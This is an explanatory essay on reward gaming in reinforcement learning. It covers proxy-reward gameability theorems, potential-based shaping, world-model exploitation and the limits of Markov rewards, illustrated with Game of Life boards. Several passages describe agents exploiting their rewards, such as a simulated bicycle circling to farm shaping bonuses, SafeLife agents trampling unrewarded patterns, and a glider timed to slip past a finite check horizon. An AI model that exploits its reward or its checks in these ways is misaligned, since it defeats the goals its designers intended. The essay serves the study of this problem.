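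The missing case matters for Kasewa's question because it is the only one in which an ungameable reward is useful. Without it, the theorem would rule out an ungameable reward even for a designer who had written down the true reward.

### What equivalent rewards may differ in

According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), two rewards that order all policies the same way can differ only by a positive scaling factor, S′-redistribution and potential shaping. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that S′-redistribution raises the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lowers it for another, balancing the changes according to the outcomes' probabilities. In Life each action has only one outcome, so S′-redistribution doesn't change the reward for any transition that can happen.

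Potential shaping is more useful. The designer assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run, the Φ added for arriving in a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the added rewards total −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, whatever the agent does.

On the nine-cell board, the agent is rewarded for changed cells. If Φ is the number of live cells, every policy that starts from a blinker, which has three live cells, loses exactly 3. Leaving the blinker alone is then worth 37 instead of 40, and building a block is worth 1.8 instead of 4.8, so their order is the same. The agent gets an immediate reward for each increase in live cells, which may change how it learns, but these rewards cannot raise its long-run return. A large enough plain bonus for live cells would have reversed the order.

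*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that adding a term to a reward preserves the order of policies under every possible main reward only if the term, taken alone, gives every policy the same return. Any bonus or penalty that would influence an agent by itself therefore changes the order for some main reward. The designer may want that change, as with a penalty for side effects, but then the term's safety depends on the main reward.

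### Near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies

The theorem doesn't depend on policies that no competent agent would follow. A well-trained agent should do nearly as well as possible by its reward and rarely act at random, and Skalse and colleagues considered both restrictions. They call a policy ε-suboptimal if its return is within ε of the best possible, and δ-deterministic if in every state it takes some action with probability at least δ. The theorem still holds for any ε above 0 and any δ below 1.

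This is because both sets contain open sets. If an optimal policy is changed to choose actions at random a tiny fraction of the time, its return falls only slightly, because return varies continuously with the action probabilities. When that fraction is small enough, the changed policy and all policies close to it are within ε of the best, which is all the theorem requires. The same argument works for the δ-deterministic set, starting from a deterministic policy.

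The damage can still be large, as in the example with three places. An agent that chooses the best place 99% of the time and the worst place 1% of the time earns 9.91 in true reward and 0.99 from the proxy. An agent that always chooses the middle place earns 4 in true reward and 1 from the proxy. Both agents choose one place at least 99% of the time and come within 0.01 of the highest possible proxy return, yet the proxy ranks the much worse policy higher.

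According to Skalse's forum post, the theorem also covers the set of policies sufficiently close to a base policy. Keeping an agent near a base policy, as *Correlated Proxies* recommends, can therefore limit how much true reward is lost, but it cannot make the proxy ungameable.

A simplified reward may be ungameable on a policy set that leaves out some policies arbitrarily close to each member. Finite sets do this, including the cleaning robot's eight policies and the deterministic policies of any finite world. But a guarantee over a finite set can be narrow. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repaired reward is ungameable on a set of just two policies, one that is optimal for the repaired reward and a reference policy.

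### When the agent's model of the world is wrong

So far the world's rules have been fixed and the agent's reward has been wrong, but an agent with the right reward can also be wrong about the rules. Some agents learn a world model, which predicts the result of each action, and use it to plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) defines exploitation of such a model by analogy with gaming. A model is exploitable if, under the same reward, some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. The paper calls any such reversal a value inversion, whether it comes from the reward or the model.

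Suppose an agent on the nine-cell board gets one point per live cell and has learned every part of the Life rule except overcrowding, so its model keeps cells alive when they have more than three live neighbours. The board starts full. If the agent leaves it alone, the model predicts nine live cells forever, for a return of 90. In reality, only the four corners survive the first update and nothing survives the second, so the return is 4.

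An alternative policy switches off the centre cell at the start. The model predicts that the remaining ring of eight cells will last forever, for a return of 80. On the real board, the ring shrinks to its four corners. If the policy then switches the centre on, the next update produces a diamond of four cells called a tub, which is a still life, and the return is 40. Doing nothing therefore has a higher predicted return than this policy (90 against 80) but a lower real return (4 against 40).

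Skalse and colleagues' proof doesn't carry over to this problem because it relies on both rewards being in the same world, where a policy has a single list of visit counts and both returns are linear in it. With two sets of rules, the same policy has two different lists, so there is no shared space in which to compare directions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues instead compare the returns as functions of the action probabilities. These functions aren't linear, but each is a ratio of polynomials, which is smooth enough for calculus.

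At each policy, the gradient of a return is the direction of change in the action probabilities that raises the return fastest. If the gradients of J₁ and J₂ point in different directions at some policy in the open set, some small change in the policy raises J₁ and lowers J₂. A small step each way along that line gives an inverted pair. The longest part of the proof shows that if the gradients point the same way throughout the open set, J₁ and J₂ order all policies identically, including those far outside it. So whenever a policy set contains an open set, any two non-trivial return functions are either equivalent or have an inverted pair in the policy set. Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case, as does the corresponding statement about world models, which again covers near-optimal and nearly deterministic policies.

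Since nearly every learned model has some error, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also ask when the inversions must be small. They call two models ε-exploitable if some pair of policies differs by more than ε in one direction under the first model and by more than ε in the other direction under the second. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error the model makes, for any state and action, in the probability of any set of next states. No inversion exceeds ε as long as 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the agent effectively plans, is at most

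H(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With γ = 0.9, the agent plans about 10 steps ahead and its return can't exceed 10. Under the formula, δ must be at most 1/81, or about 1.2%, to rule out inversions larger than 1.

That is a reasonable target for a world with random events, but the guarantee is nearly useless in Life. Life's rules involve no chance, so a model that predicts the wrong board gives the right one a probability of zero, and one mistake anywhere makes δ equal to 1. The formula then reduces to 1 + ε, and planning 10 steps ahead is guaranteed to be safe only if the designer can tolerate inversions of 9 out of a possible 10. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that some worlds reach this bound, but a particular mistake may do much less harm, for example if it concerns a board the agent never sees.

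### Narrow tasks and broad values

Some researchers use a reward function to specify a narrow task, such as washing dishes, and others hope to use one to express human values in general. If the general reward is the true one, the narrow reward is a proxy for it, and the pair is gameable unless both rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a designer cannot specify a narrow task and be certain that doing it better will never conflict with anything else people care about. In a small example of such a conflict, SafeLife agents rewarded only for their task went through the green patterns in their way.

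On this reading, a reward must either encode broad values, which Skalse and colleagues think may be intractable, or remain open to gaming. They suggest exploring methods that do not simply maximise a reward, such as imitating people, adding constraints, or choosing at random among the best few per cent of policies. For those who do train on a learned reward, Skalse and colleagues recommend using it to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking that policy before using it.

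The conclusion follows if "safe" means that no reversal exists anywhere. Under that definition, a proxy that misranks two policies by a billionth of a point is unsafe, just as a disastrous one is. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and caution against drawing strong conclusions from it. They suggest that future definitions could ignore reversals below some size or count how many there are. *Correlated Proxies* calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and also notes that a proxy needs some initial connection to the goal. Training an agent on the negative of the true reward would lower the true reward, but hardly anyone would call that gaming, because nobody would have chosen such a proxy.

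Another difficulty is that the definition treats a policy with a high true reward and a low proxy reward as being as much of a problem as the reverse. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank doing so below a clean plate. But counting only harmful changes would not fix the definition. Whenever the two rewards rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, switching from the one with the higher true reward to the one with the higher proxy reward makes things worse. The risk depends on whether training is likely to lead the agent to make that switch, which the theorem does not address.

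Skalse and colleagues worry about simple policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, since an agent may come across these early in training. In the example with three places, an untrained agent that picks a place at random follows such a policy, with an average true reward of 5 and an average proxy reward of 0.67. If training teaches it to stay in the middle place, its proxy reward rises to 1, the maximum, but its true reward falls to 4. Training could just as well have led it to the best place, where the true reward is 10, because the proxy reward there is also 1.

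## When do ungameable simplified rewards exist?

The impossibility theorem covers policy sets that contain every slight variation on some policy, so it never applies to a finite set. Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that if a finite set contains at least two policies with different visit counts, then for any reward function, some other reward is ungameable with it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A finite world has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the theorem applies to any agent that never acts at random.

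### Turning a reward until two policies tie

The proof gradually turns the true reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. Returns change smoothly, so no preference can reverse without first becoming a tie. At the first tie, the new reward is ungameable because it has not yet reversed any preference, but it is not equivalent to the true reward because it gives the same return to two policies that the true reward ranks differently.

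Skalse and colleagues analyze an environment small enough to check by hand. It has two states, pictured here as rooms 0 and 1. At each step the agent chooses which room to be in next. It starts in either room with equal probability, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: always go to room 0, always go to room 1, stay in the starting room, or switch rooms at every step.

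Suppose that in room 0, choosing room 0 earns 0 and choosing room 1 earns 3. In room 1, choosing room 1 earns 1 and choosing room 0 earns x. Let the true reward have x = 1. Changing x alone is enough to see the proof at work:

| x | Go to 0 | Stay | Go to 1 | Switch | Compared with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Gameable |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Ungameable, with one tie |
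| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | The true reward |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Ungameable, with one tie |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Gameable |

The row for x = 2 is the example in the paper. Each return is the average over the two starting rooms:

- Going to room 0 earns nothing from room 0. From room 1 it earns 2 once and then nothing. The average is (0 + 2)/2 = 1.
- Staying earns nothing in room 0. In room 1 it earns 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The average is again 1.
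- Going to room 1 earns 3 from room 0, followed by ½ × 2 for staying there, which makes 4. From room 1 it earns 2. The average is 3.
- Switching is worth V₀ = 3 + ½V₁ from room 0 and V₁ = 2 + ½V₀ from room 1. The solution is V₀ = 16/3 and V₁ = 14/3, and the average is 5.

For any x strictly between 0 and 2, the order is the same as under the true reward. At x = 2, "go to 0" ties with "stay", and above 2 it ranks higher. At x = 0, "switch" ties with "go to 1", and below 0 it ranks lower. The interesting proxies are the boundary cases, x = 0 and x = 2.

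### The correction of 2026

As originally stated, Theorem 2 is false for some very small policy sets. With only two policies, a reward must either rank one above the other or rank them equally. If the true reward ranks the first higher, a proxy that does the same is equivalent, one that ranks them equally is trivial, and one that ranks the second higher is gameable.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that the theorem also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. The visit counts of any two policies lie on one line. Those of three policies can too, for example when one agent always stays in the best place, one always stays in the worst, and one tosses a coin each time to choose between them. Every reward puts the third agent exactly halfway between the other two, so a reward can only keep the original order, reverse it, or make all three tie. The proof turns the reward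 until policies first tie, but when the visit counts lie on one line, every pair ties at the same moment, so the reward at that point is trivial.

If three policies are not on a line, the turn can avoid the trivial rewards and the original proof works. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the correction minor, which seems right, since few policy sets of interest have fewer than three policies or lie entirely on a line.

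They also show that the theorem has no counterpart for an agent that has the right reward but the wrong model of the world's rules. Their counterexample has two states and three policies. One policy earns a point in both states, another earns nothing in either, and the third earns a point in only one. The third policy ranks second whatever the rules for moving between the states. All models therefore rank the policies in the same order, so no pair is harmless without being equivalent, and a wrong model cannot mislead anyone about which policy is better. It is an open question when harmless but non-equivalent models exist on a finite set of policies.

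### Ungameable is not the same as simplified

An ungameable proxy may still make distinctions that the designer doesn't care about. For example, the cleaning robot's owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy [1, 1, 0] gives a higher reward for cleaning only the attic than for cleaning only the kitchen. The proxy is still ungameable because it never reverses any of the owner's preferences.

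Skalse and colleagues call a proxy a *simplification* if it ties at least one pair of policies that the true reward ranks differently, reverses no pair, and keeps every tie the true reward already has. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth [1, 2, 4], so the eight combinations of rooms are worth 0 through 7. The proxy [0, 2, 4] is a simplification because it gives the attic no value, which rounds every odd total down to the even number below it.

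A designer has limited control over which outcomes a simplification treats as equal. Suppose the owner wants to ignore the attic only when the other two rooms are clean. Cleaning all three rooms must then earn the same reward as cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen, so the reward for the attic must be zero. But then cleaning the attic adds nothing in any combination, including when it is the only room the robot cleans.

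In the two-room world, the four returns constrain one another in a similar way. Writing out the visit counts gives an identity that holds for every reward:

2J(go to 0) + 2J(go to 1) = 3J(stay) + J(switch).

So the average of the two "go" policies always lies a quarter of the way from "stay" to "switch". No reward can rank both "go" policies above the other two, or both below, which rules out eight of the 24 strict orders. The exact position of the average rules out four more. Skalse and colleagues checked the orders by computer and also found that rewards can produce only 12 of the 24.

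The identity also limits which policies can tie. Under the true reward with x = 1, the order from worst to best is "go to 0", "stay", "go to 1", "switch". If the middle two tie, the identity puts "go to 0" halfway between "stay" and "switch". But a simplification can't rank "go to 0" above "stay", so all four must tie and the proxy is trivial. A designer can therefore make the bottom pair or the top pair tie, as in the table, but not the middle pair.

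### Counting dimensions

Theorem 3 gives a general test for whether a non-trivial simplification exists on a finite set of policies. Let D be the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ. Let T be the number of independent directions in which visit counts differ between policies that tie under the true reward. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when T is at most D − 2.

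For its effect on these policies, a reward can be treated as a vector in a D-dimensional space. Each tie between policies that the designer must keep removes one dimension, unless that tie already follows from earlier ones. If only one dimension is left, the designer can only rescale the vector, which creates no new ties unless it shrinks to zero and makes the reward trivial, or flip it, which reverses every preference. If two dimensions are left, the designer can also rotate the vector until policies that had different values become tied.

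The eight policies of the cleaning robot are the corners of a cube, so D is 3. If the rooms are worth [1, 2, 4], no policies tie, so T is 0 and a simplification exists. If they are worth [1, 1, 1], the attic ties with the bedroom and the bedroom with the kitchen, so T is 2 and there is no simplification. A proxy that keeps those ties must give every room the same value, and only the size of that value can vary. An owner who cares equally about all rooms therefore has an ungameable proxy but no simplification.

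The test printed in the paper is slightly too permissive. It counts the independent lists of visit counts instead of the independent directions between them, so its result is one higher than D. In the two-room world, it gives 3, while D is 2. The proxy with x = 2 already has one tie, and the printed test would allow a further simplification. But the identity shows that adding any other tie makes all four policies equal, as Skalse and colleagues found. The printed test also wrongly passes the case of two policies, the smallest case that the 2026 correction excludes from Theorem 2.

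Some infinite policy sets also allow simplifications, although no general test for them exists. Skalse and colleagues drew two examples, each built from three policies. The agent that chooses between a best, a middle and a worst place, with true rewards of 10, 4 and 1, can serve as a numerical example. Its proxy reward is 1 for the best place and 0 for the others.

If the agent can either stay in the best place or mix the middle and worst places in any proportion, the proxy is a simplification. Every mixture earns 0 from the proxy and at most 4 in true reward, while the best place earns more under both. If the agent can instead either stay in the middle place or mix the best and worst, the proxy is gameable, even though this policy set also consists of one policy and one line of mixtures. Switching from the middle place to a mixture that visits the best place a tenth of the time raises the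 proxy reward from 0 to 0.1 but lowers the true reward from 4 to 1.9.

### The nine-cell board

The nine-cell board has a finite number of deterministic policies, 10⁵¹², and their visit counts do not all lie on one line. So any true reward on this board, including one that captures flourishing, has an ungameable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The answer to Kasewa's question, taken literally, is therefore yes for an agent that never randomises.

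This result has limited practical use. The proof constructs the simplified reward by rotating the true reward, so a designer who cannot write down the true reward cannot use this method. Checking a proxy found by other means is also hard, because a single pair of policies ranked in the opposite order from the true reward makes the proxy gameable, and finding that pair requires knowing how the true reward ranks it.

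The proxy may also be no easier to write down than the original, because "simplified" here means only that it distinguishes fewer policies. In the two-room world, the true reward and its simplification are both tables of four numbers, and they differ only in one entry, which changes from 1 to 2. On the nine-cell board, both would be tables of 5,120 numbers. The board also has so many policies that some pair is likely to be almost tied from the start, in which case the turn would stop almost immediately and the proxy would be nearly identical to the true reward. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the short, quick-to-compute reward that Kasewa wanted.

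The guarantee also fails if the agent makes an occasional random choice. Suppose the proxy has x = 2 and the agent always goes to room 0, except that from room 0 it goes to room 1 one time in 20. This policy has a return of 1.29 under the proxy and 0.76 under the true reward, while staying put has a return of 1 under both. The two rewards therefore rank these policies in opposite orders, which did not happen with any pair of the four deterministic policies. Many learning algorithms explore by making random choices, so an agent can leave the set of policies the guarantee covers during training, even if its final policy is deterministic.

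### A bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known constructive result avoids these difficulties because it applies to a narrower problem, in which the designer already has a reward worth optimising and wants to add hints that speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

Designing an ungameable simplified reward takes care. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance on a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Random steering almost never reaches the goal, so they added a reward for riding towards it. In their first experiments, they did not penalise riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, collecting the reward whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing when it headed away.

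Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplifies the problem to a row of a few positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still gives −1. Going forward and back therefore gains 1 each time. Without discounting, an agent that does this forever collects more than the 100 points at the goal.

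A penalty of 3 for each step back fixes this. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem about potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′. Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Every policy collects the same total bonus from a given start, so the agent gains nothing by riding in circles.

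The bonus lowers the long-run value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so whichever action was best before is still best. This is true for any Φ. A poor choice of Φ can slow learning, but it can't change the optimal policy.

Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Every state then has a value of zero after shaping, and the agent only has to learn which action to take next. A designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent, but a rough estimate can help. On a grid where each move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction, a designer could estimate a state's value as minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8.

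The guarantee needs an extra condition for tasks that end. If an episode stops after T steps, the bonuses add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), so an agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removes this incentive by setting the potential of every final state to zero.

The potential may also change during training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews rewards that designers or algorithms revise as the agent learns. The guarantee still holds if the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state uses the same version of the potential as the amount added when it arrived there. The guarantee covers only bonuses added to a task reward, so a learned reward that replaces the task reward needs its own proof.

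### Why no other bonus is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that a bonus without this form is misleading for some choice of rules and main reward. *Robusta* (2021) restates the theorem as saying that, in such a case, no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it.

The converse means that a designer who knows nothing about the rules or the main reward can rely only on potential-based bonuses. Other bonuses can still be harmless in particular worlds. On a one-way track, where the bicycle can only move forward, the original bonus would be harmless because every rider would collect it equally often. Bahrpeyma describes wider classes of safe bonus, but they need additional assumptions about the world or a more detailed description of its states. In the Game of Life the designer does know the rules, so other bonuses may be safe on a particular board, but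 the designer would have to check them against that board and main reward.

Potential-based shaping could help with one problem in Kokotajlo's list of ten good patterns, which is that the score stays at zero until the board holds all ten. If the agent earned that score at each step, a designer could let Φ be the number of types already present. The agent would then gain almost a point for making a new type and lose a point for destroying the last copy of one, so it could learn before the set was complete. But shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so although the added rewards wouldn't distort the main reward, they wouldn't fix its flaws either. If the best policy was to cover the board with identical tiles, it still would be.

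### SafeLife's reward

The reward in SafeLife looks very much like potential-based shaping. Apart from the extra point for reaching the exit, Wainwright and Eckersley pay the agent for the change in the board's point value, V:

R = V(s′) − V(s).

The only difference from shaping with Φ = V is the missing γ. That difference matters, because with γ in place every policy on an endless run would earn −V(s₀), and the reward would be trivial. To see what the agent actually earns, write out the discounted sum over such a run:

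Σ γᵗ[V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)] = Σ γᵗV(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗV(sₜ).

The last sum is V(s₀) plus γ times the sum before it, because it contains the same terms one step later. Substituting this in gives

return = −V(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗV(sₜ₊₁).

The agent can't affect V(s₀). The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ add up to 1, so the rest is a weighted average of the board's future value, with earlier steps counting for more. A reward for change therefore ranks policies exactly as a reward for the state of the board would. The agent earns more the sooner its goals are complete and the longer they stay complete.

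Suppose a pattern in the goal area is worth 3 points and γ is 0.9. An agent that builds it at once and leaves it alone earns 3. An agent that builds it, destroys it on the next step, and carries on alternating earns

3 − 2.7 + 2.43 − … = 3/1.9 ≈ 1.58.

If the reward gave 3 points for building and had no penalty for destroying, the same loop would earn about 15.8, and the agent would earn far more by repeating it than by leaving a finished pattern in place. SafeLife's reward avoids this flaw, which the bicycle reward had.

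Runs in SafeLife end when the agent reaches the exit. Without discounting, the return is the final value of the board minus its starting value, plus the point for leaving. Later changes to the board don't count, so the agent keeps the points for a goal pattern even if the pattern is about to collapse when the agent leaves.

The larger gap is that V still omits the green patterns, and sparing them can substantially reduce the agent's discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, if an agent takes three extra steps to walk around a green oscillator, all its later rewards are multiplied by 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it would have collected 10 points immediately after a direct crossing, the detour reduces their discounted value by 2.7 points.

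## Can the intended goal itself be written as a reward function?

SafeLife's reward went wrong because it left out the green patterns. In a finite world, a designer could in principle avoid any omission by listing every state of the board with its value. No agent could game this table, because it would be the true reward.

For the 3 × 3 board, the table has 512 entries. If the designer doesn't care about rotations and reflections, only 102 different boards remain, and the designer could grade them in an afternoon. An 8 × 8 board has 2⁶⁴ states, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Filling in that table at a million entries per second would take about 585,000 years, and symmetry would reduce the work by a factor of only about eight.

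### Compressing the table

A hand-written reward for a larger board is therefore a rule that compresses the table, short enough to write down but able to generate every entry. Compression doesn't have to introduce errors. If someone wants as many live cells as possible, the rule "count the live cells" gives every board exactly the value they would give it.

But few goals have short rules. Suppose the designer only wants to sort the 8 × 8 boards into good and bad. There are 2 raised to the power 1.8 × 10¹⁹ ways to do this, but only about 2 raised to the power 8 million programs up to a million characters long, so nearly all of these goals cannot be written as a program that short.

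A person's judgements about the 1.8 × 10¹⁹ boards presumably follow from far fewer ideas, so the goal may still fit a short rule. But a designer needs some reason to think that a particular short rule matches the goal. Checking the rule on a few hundred boards leaves almost all of them unchecked, and an agent may reach any of those.

### Goals that no table can hold

A table of states also assumes that the goal depends only on how good each state is. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines a slightly less restrictive assumption, that the goal can be written as a Markov reward. This is the standard kind of reward, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier. The paper considers tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, or an ordering of trajectories, which are sequences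 of states and actions. It proves that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One of their examples has two states and two actions. Picture two rooms that the agent visits in turn, whatever it does, each with a left and a right button. The designer wants the agent to press left in one room and right in the other, and doesn't mind which way round. Write LR for the policy that presses left in the first room and right in the second. The return is what the agent earns from its button in the first room plus what it earns from its button in the second, so

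J(LR) + J(RL) = J(LL) + J(RR),

because each side contains every button exactly once. If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No Markov reward can therefore express the goal.

The same thing happens on an ordinary grid if the designer wants the agent to pick any direction and stick to it. A reward that makes "always north" and "always east" equally good also makes it optimal to go north from one square and east from the next.

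Goals that no reward function can express are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tried, in worlds that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

They also provide an algorithm that finds a reward whenever one exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

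1. List the "fringe", which is every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Calculate the visit counts of all these policies.
3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and each fringe policy to fall short by at least ε.
4. Search for the reward that makes ε as large as possible. If the largest ε is zero, no reward expresses the task.

Return is linear in visit counts, so the search is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. On the nine-cell board, one acceptable policy has 512 × 9 = 4,608 policies on its fringe, which is manageable. An 8 × 8 board has too many states for the designer to list. If the reward may take only a limited set of values, the problem also becomes NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known.

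The algorithm also needs to know the world's rules. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several worlds even though no single reward works in all of them. This matters less in the Game of Life, where the designer knows the rule, but a reward designed for one size of board may still fail on another.

### Rewarding obedience

If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, however, a suitable reward function may be easy to write. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that one always exists for a deterministic policy that acts on the current state. The reward is 0 when the agent takes the action the policy would take and −1 otherwise. Every departure from the policy is penalized, so following it exactly is optimal.

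To write this reward, the designer must already know the right action in every state, which leaves little reason to train an agent. The reward also gives poor guidance to an agent that hasn't learned the optimal policy. In the example with three places, worth 10, 4 and 1, the wanted policy is to stay in the best place. The obedience reward is −1 for both of the others, so an agent that hasn't found the best place doesn't learn to prefer the place worth 4 to the place worth 1. Skalse and Abate therefore argue that a reward should reproduce the designer's whole ordering of policies. In complicated worlds, training rarely finds the optimal policy, so the ranking of the others matters.

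### Which goals have a reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the exact conditions under which a goal has a Markov reward. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning everything the agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. Four of their conditions come from the utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s:

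- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Preferences don't go round in circles.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences that meet these conditions can be represented by a utility function u, which assigns a number to each history so that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If the reward may depend on the entire history, these conditions are enough to write the goal as a reward function. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in u, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole run.

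A Markov reward requires a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. If the same experience t comes before two different histories, it must multiply the difference in their utilities by a fixed number γ(t) between 0 and 1. Utility then has the form

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

which is a reward for the present plus a discounted value for what follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal has a reward of this kind if and only if it meets all five conditions, and they have published a version of the proof that a computer can check. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had derived a similar formula for preferences that ignore the past.

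The goal with the two buttons violates the fifth condition. The designer wants the agent to press right after left and left after right, and multiplying a preference by a positive number cannot reverse it.

The theorems about gaming in the previous sections assume that a true reward exists. For the two-button goal, none exists if the state records only which room the agent is in, so those theorems cannot classify any proxy for it as gameable or ungameable. If the state also records the last button pressed, the designer can write a true reward that gives one point whenever the agent presses a different one.

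### Adding memory

*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a general way to handle rewards that depend on the past. A reward machine is a small program with a fixed number of internal states that tracks the past information the reward depends on. The agent sees the machine's state together with the world's, which makes the reward Markov again. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) describes ordinary reward machines as unsuitable for tasks that require counting and proposes a more powerful kind.

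Several people suggested to Kasewa a reward for each distinct board state. If the agent keeps acting, this rule needs a great deal of memory, because a board earns a point only if it has not appeared before. On the nine-cell board, a reward machine would have to record which of the 512 boards had already appeared, and there are 2⁵¹² possible records, about 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴. The rule still takes only one sentence to write, so a goal can be easy to state even when it is far too large for a table.

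Other languages for goals have different limits. Linear temporal logic, for example, uses terms such as "always" and "eventually" to describe how events unfold. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds an ordering of policies that this logic can express and Markov rewards cannot, and another for which the reverse is true. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews eleven such languages and lists eight as more expressive than Markov reward.

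### Several aims, risk and keeping options open

Suppose a designer shares Kokotajlo's wish for both order and disorder, scores each separately, and judges a policy by whichever total is lower. One activity gives four points for order per step and none for disorder, and another gives the reverse. An agent that chooses between them at random at every step gets two points for each per step on average, so the designer ranks it above an agent that always does the same activity. Under any single reward function, the random agent's average return is halfway between the returns of the two agents that never switch, so no reward function can rank it above both.

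Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. A single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if it is equivalent to ordering by a weighted sum of them. That excludes judging by the worst total, putting one aim strictly before another, and maximising one total while keeping another above a minimum. It also excludes Kokotajlo's score, which multiplies ten totals together, unless the state keeps a running record of those totals.

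Giving the agent several rewards at once helps. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, including the pair in the two-button example, some combination of rewards can pick out that set. The agent then needs one of the existing learning algorithms for several rewards, and the designer still has to choose the rewards.

Attitudes to risk are also hard to express as a reward. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually represent this preference with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return that equals such a utility of another Markov reward's return on every conceivable run. They add that one can exist for a particular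 world where many of those runs cannot happen.

Their last category concerns what an agent could do, whether or not it does so. A designer might want the agent always to be able to restore the original pattern. In any given world, some reward function expresses this goal, but writing it requires finding every state from which the agent can still restore the pattern. A computer could do that for all 512 states of the nine-cell board. It would be infeasible for a SafeLife board, which is one reason to use a rough substitute such as attainable utility preservation.

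### Questions about a board's eventual fate

A short, precise goal can also be impossible to compute. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* notes that the Game of Life is Turing complete, which means that for any computation, some pattern on an unbounded board can carry it out. Suppose the designer wants the agent to leave behind a block that survives forever. The agent could build a computer out of Life cells that runs a program and, if the program ever finishes, releases a glider that destroys the block. To score this board, the software would have to determine whether the program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

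Running the board can confirm that the block dies, but a block that is still there after a billion generations may die later. On a finite board, the software could in theory always determine whether the block dies, because the board must eventually repeat. On an 8 × 8 board, however, a repeat is only guaranteed within 1.8 × 10¹⁹ generations.

A reward based on the state of the board a fixed number of generations ahead is always computable, since nothing in Life can spread faster than one cell per generation. Predicting a 26 × 26 area 1,000 generations ahead on an unbounded board requires only the surrounding 2,026 × 2,026 cells. That still takes about 1.4 billion cell updates per forecast, far too many for a reward that Kasewa wanted to compute millions of times. An agent could also exploit the cut-off, for example by aiming a glider at the block from 300 diagonal cells away. The glider would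 take 1,200 generations to arrive, so a check of 1,000 generations would miss the collision.

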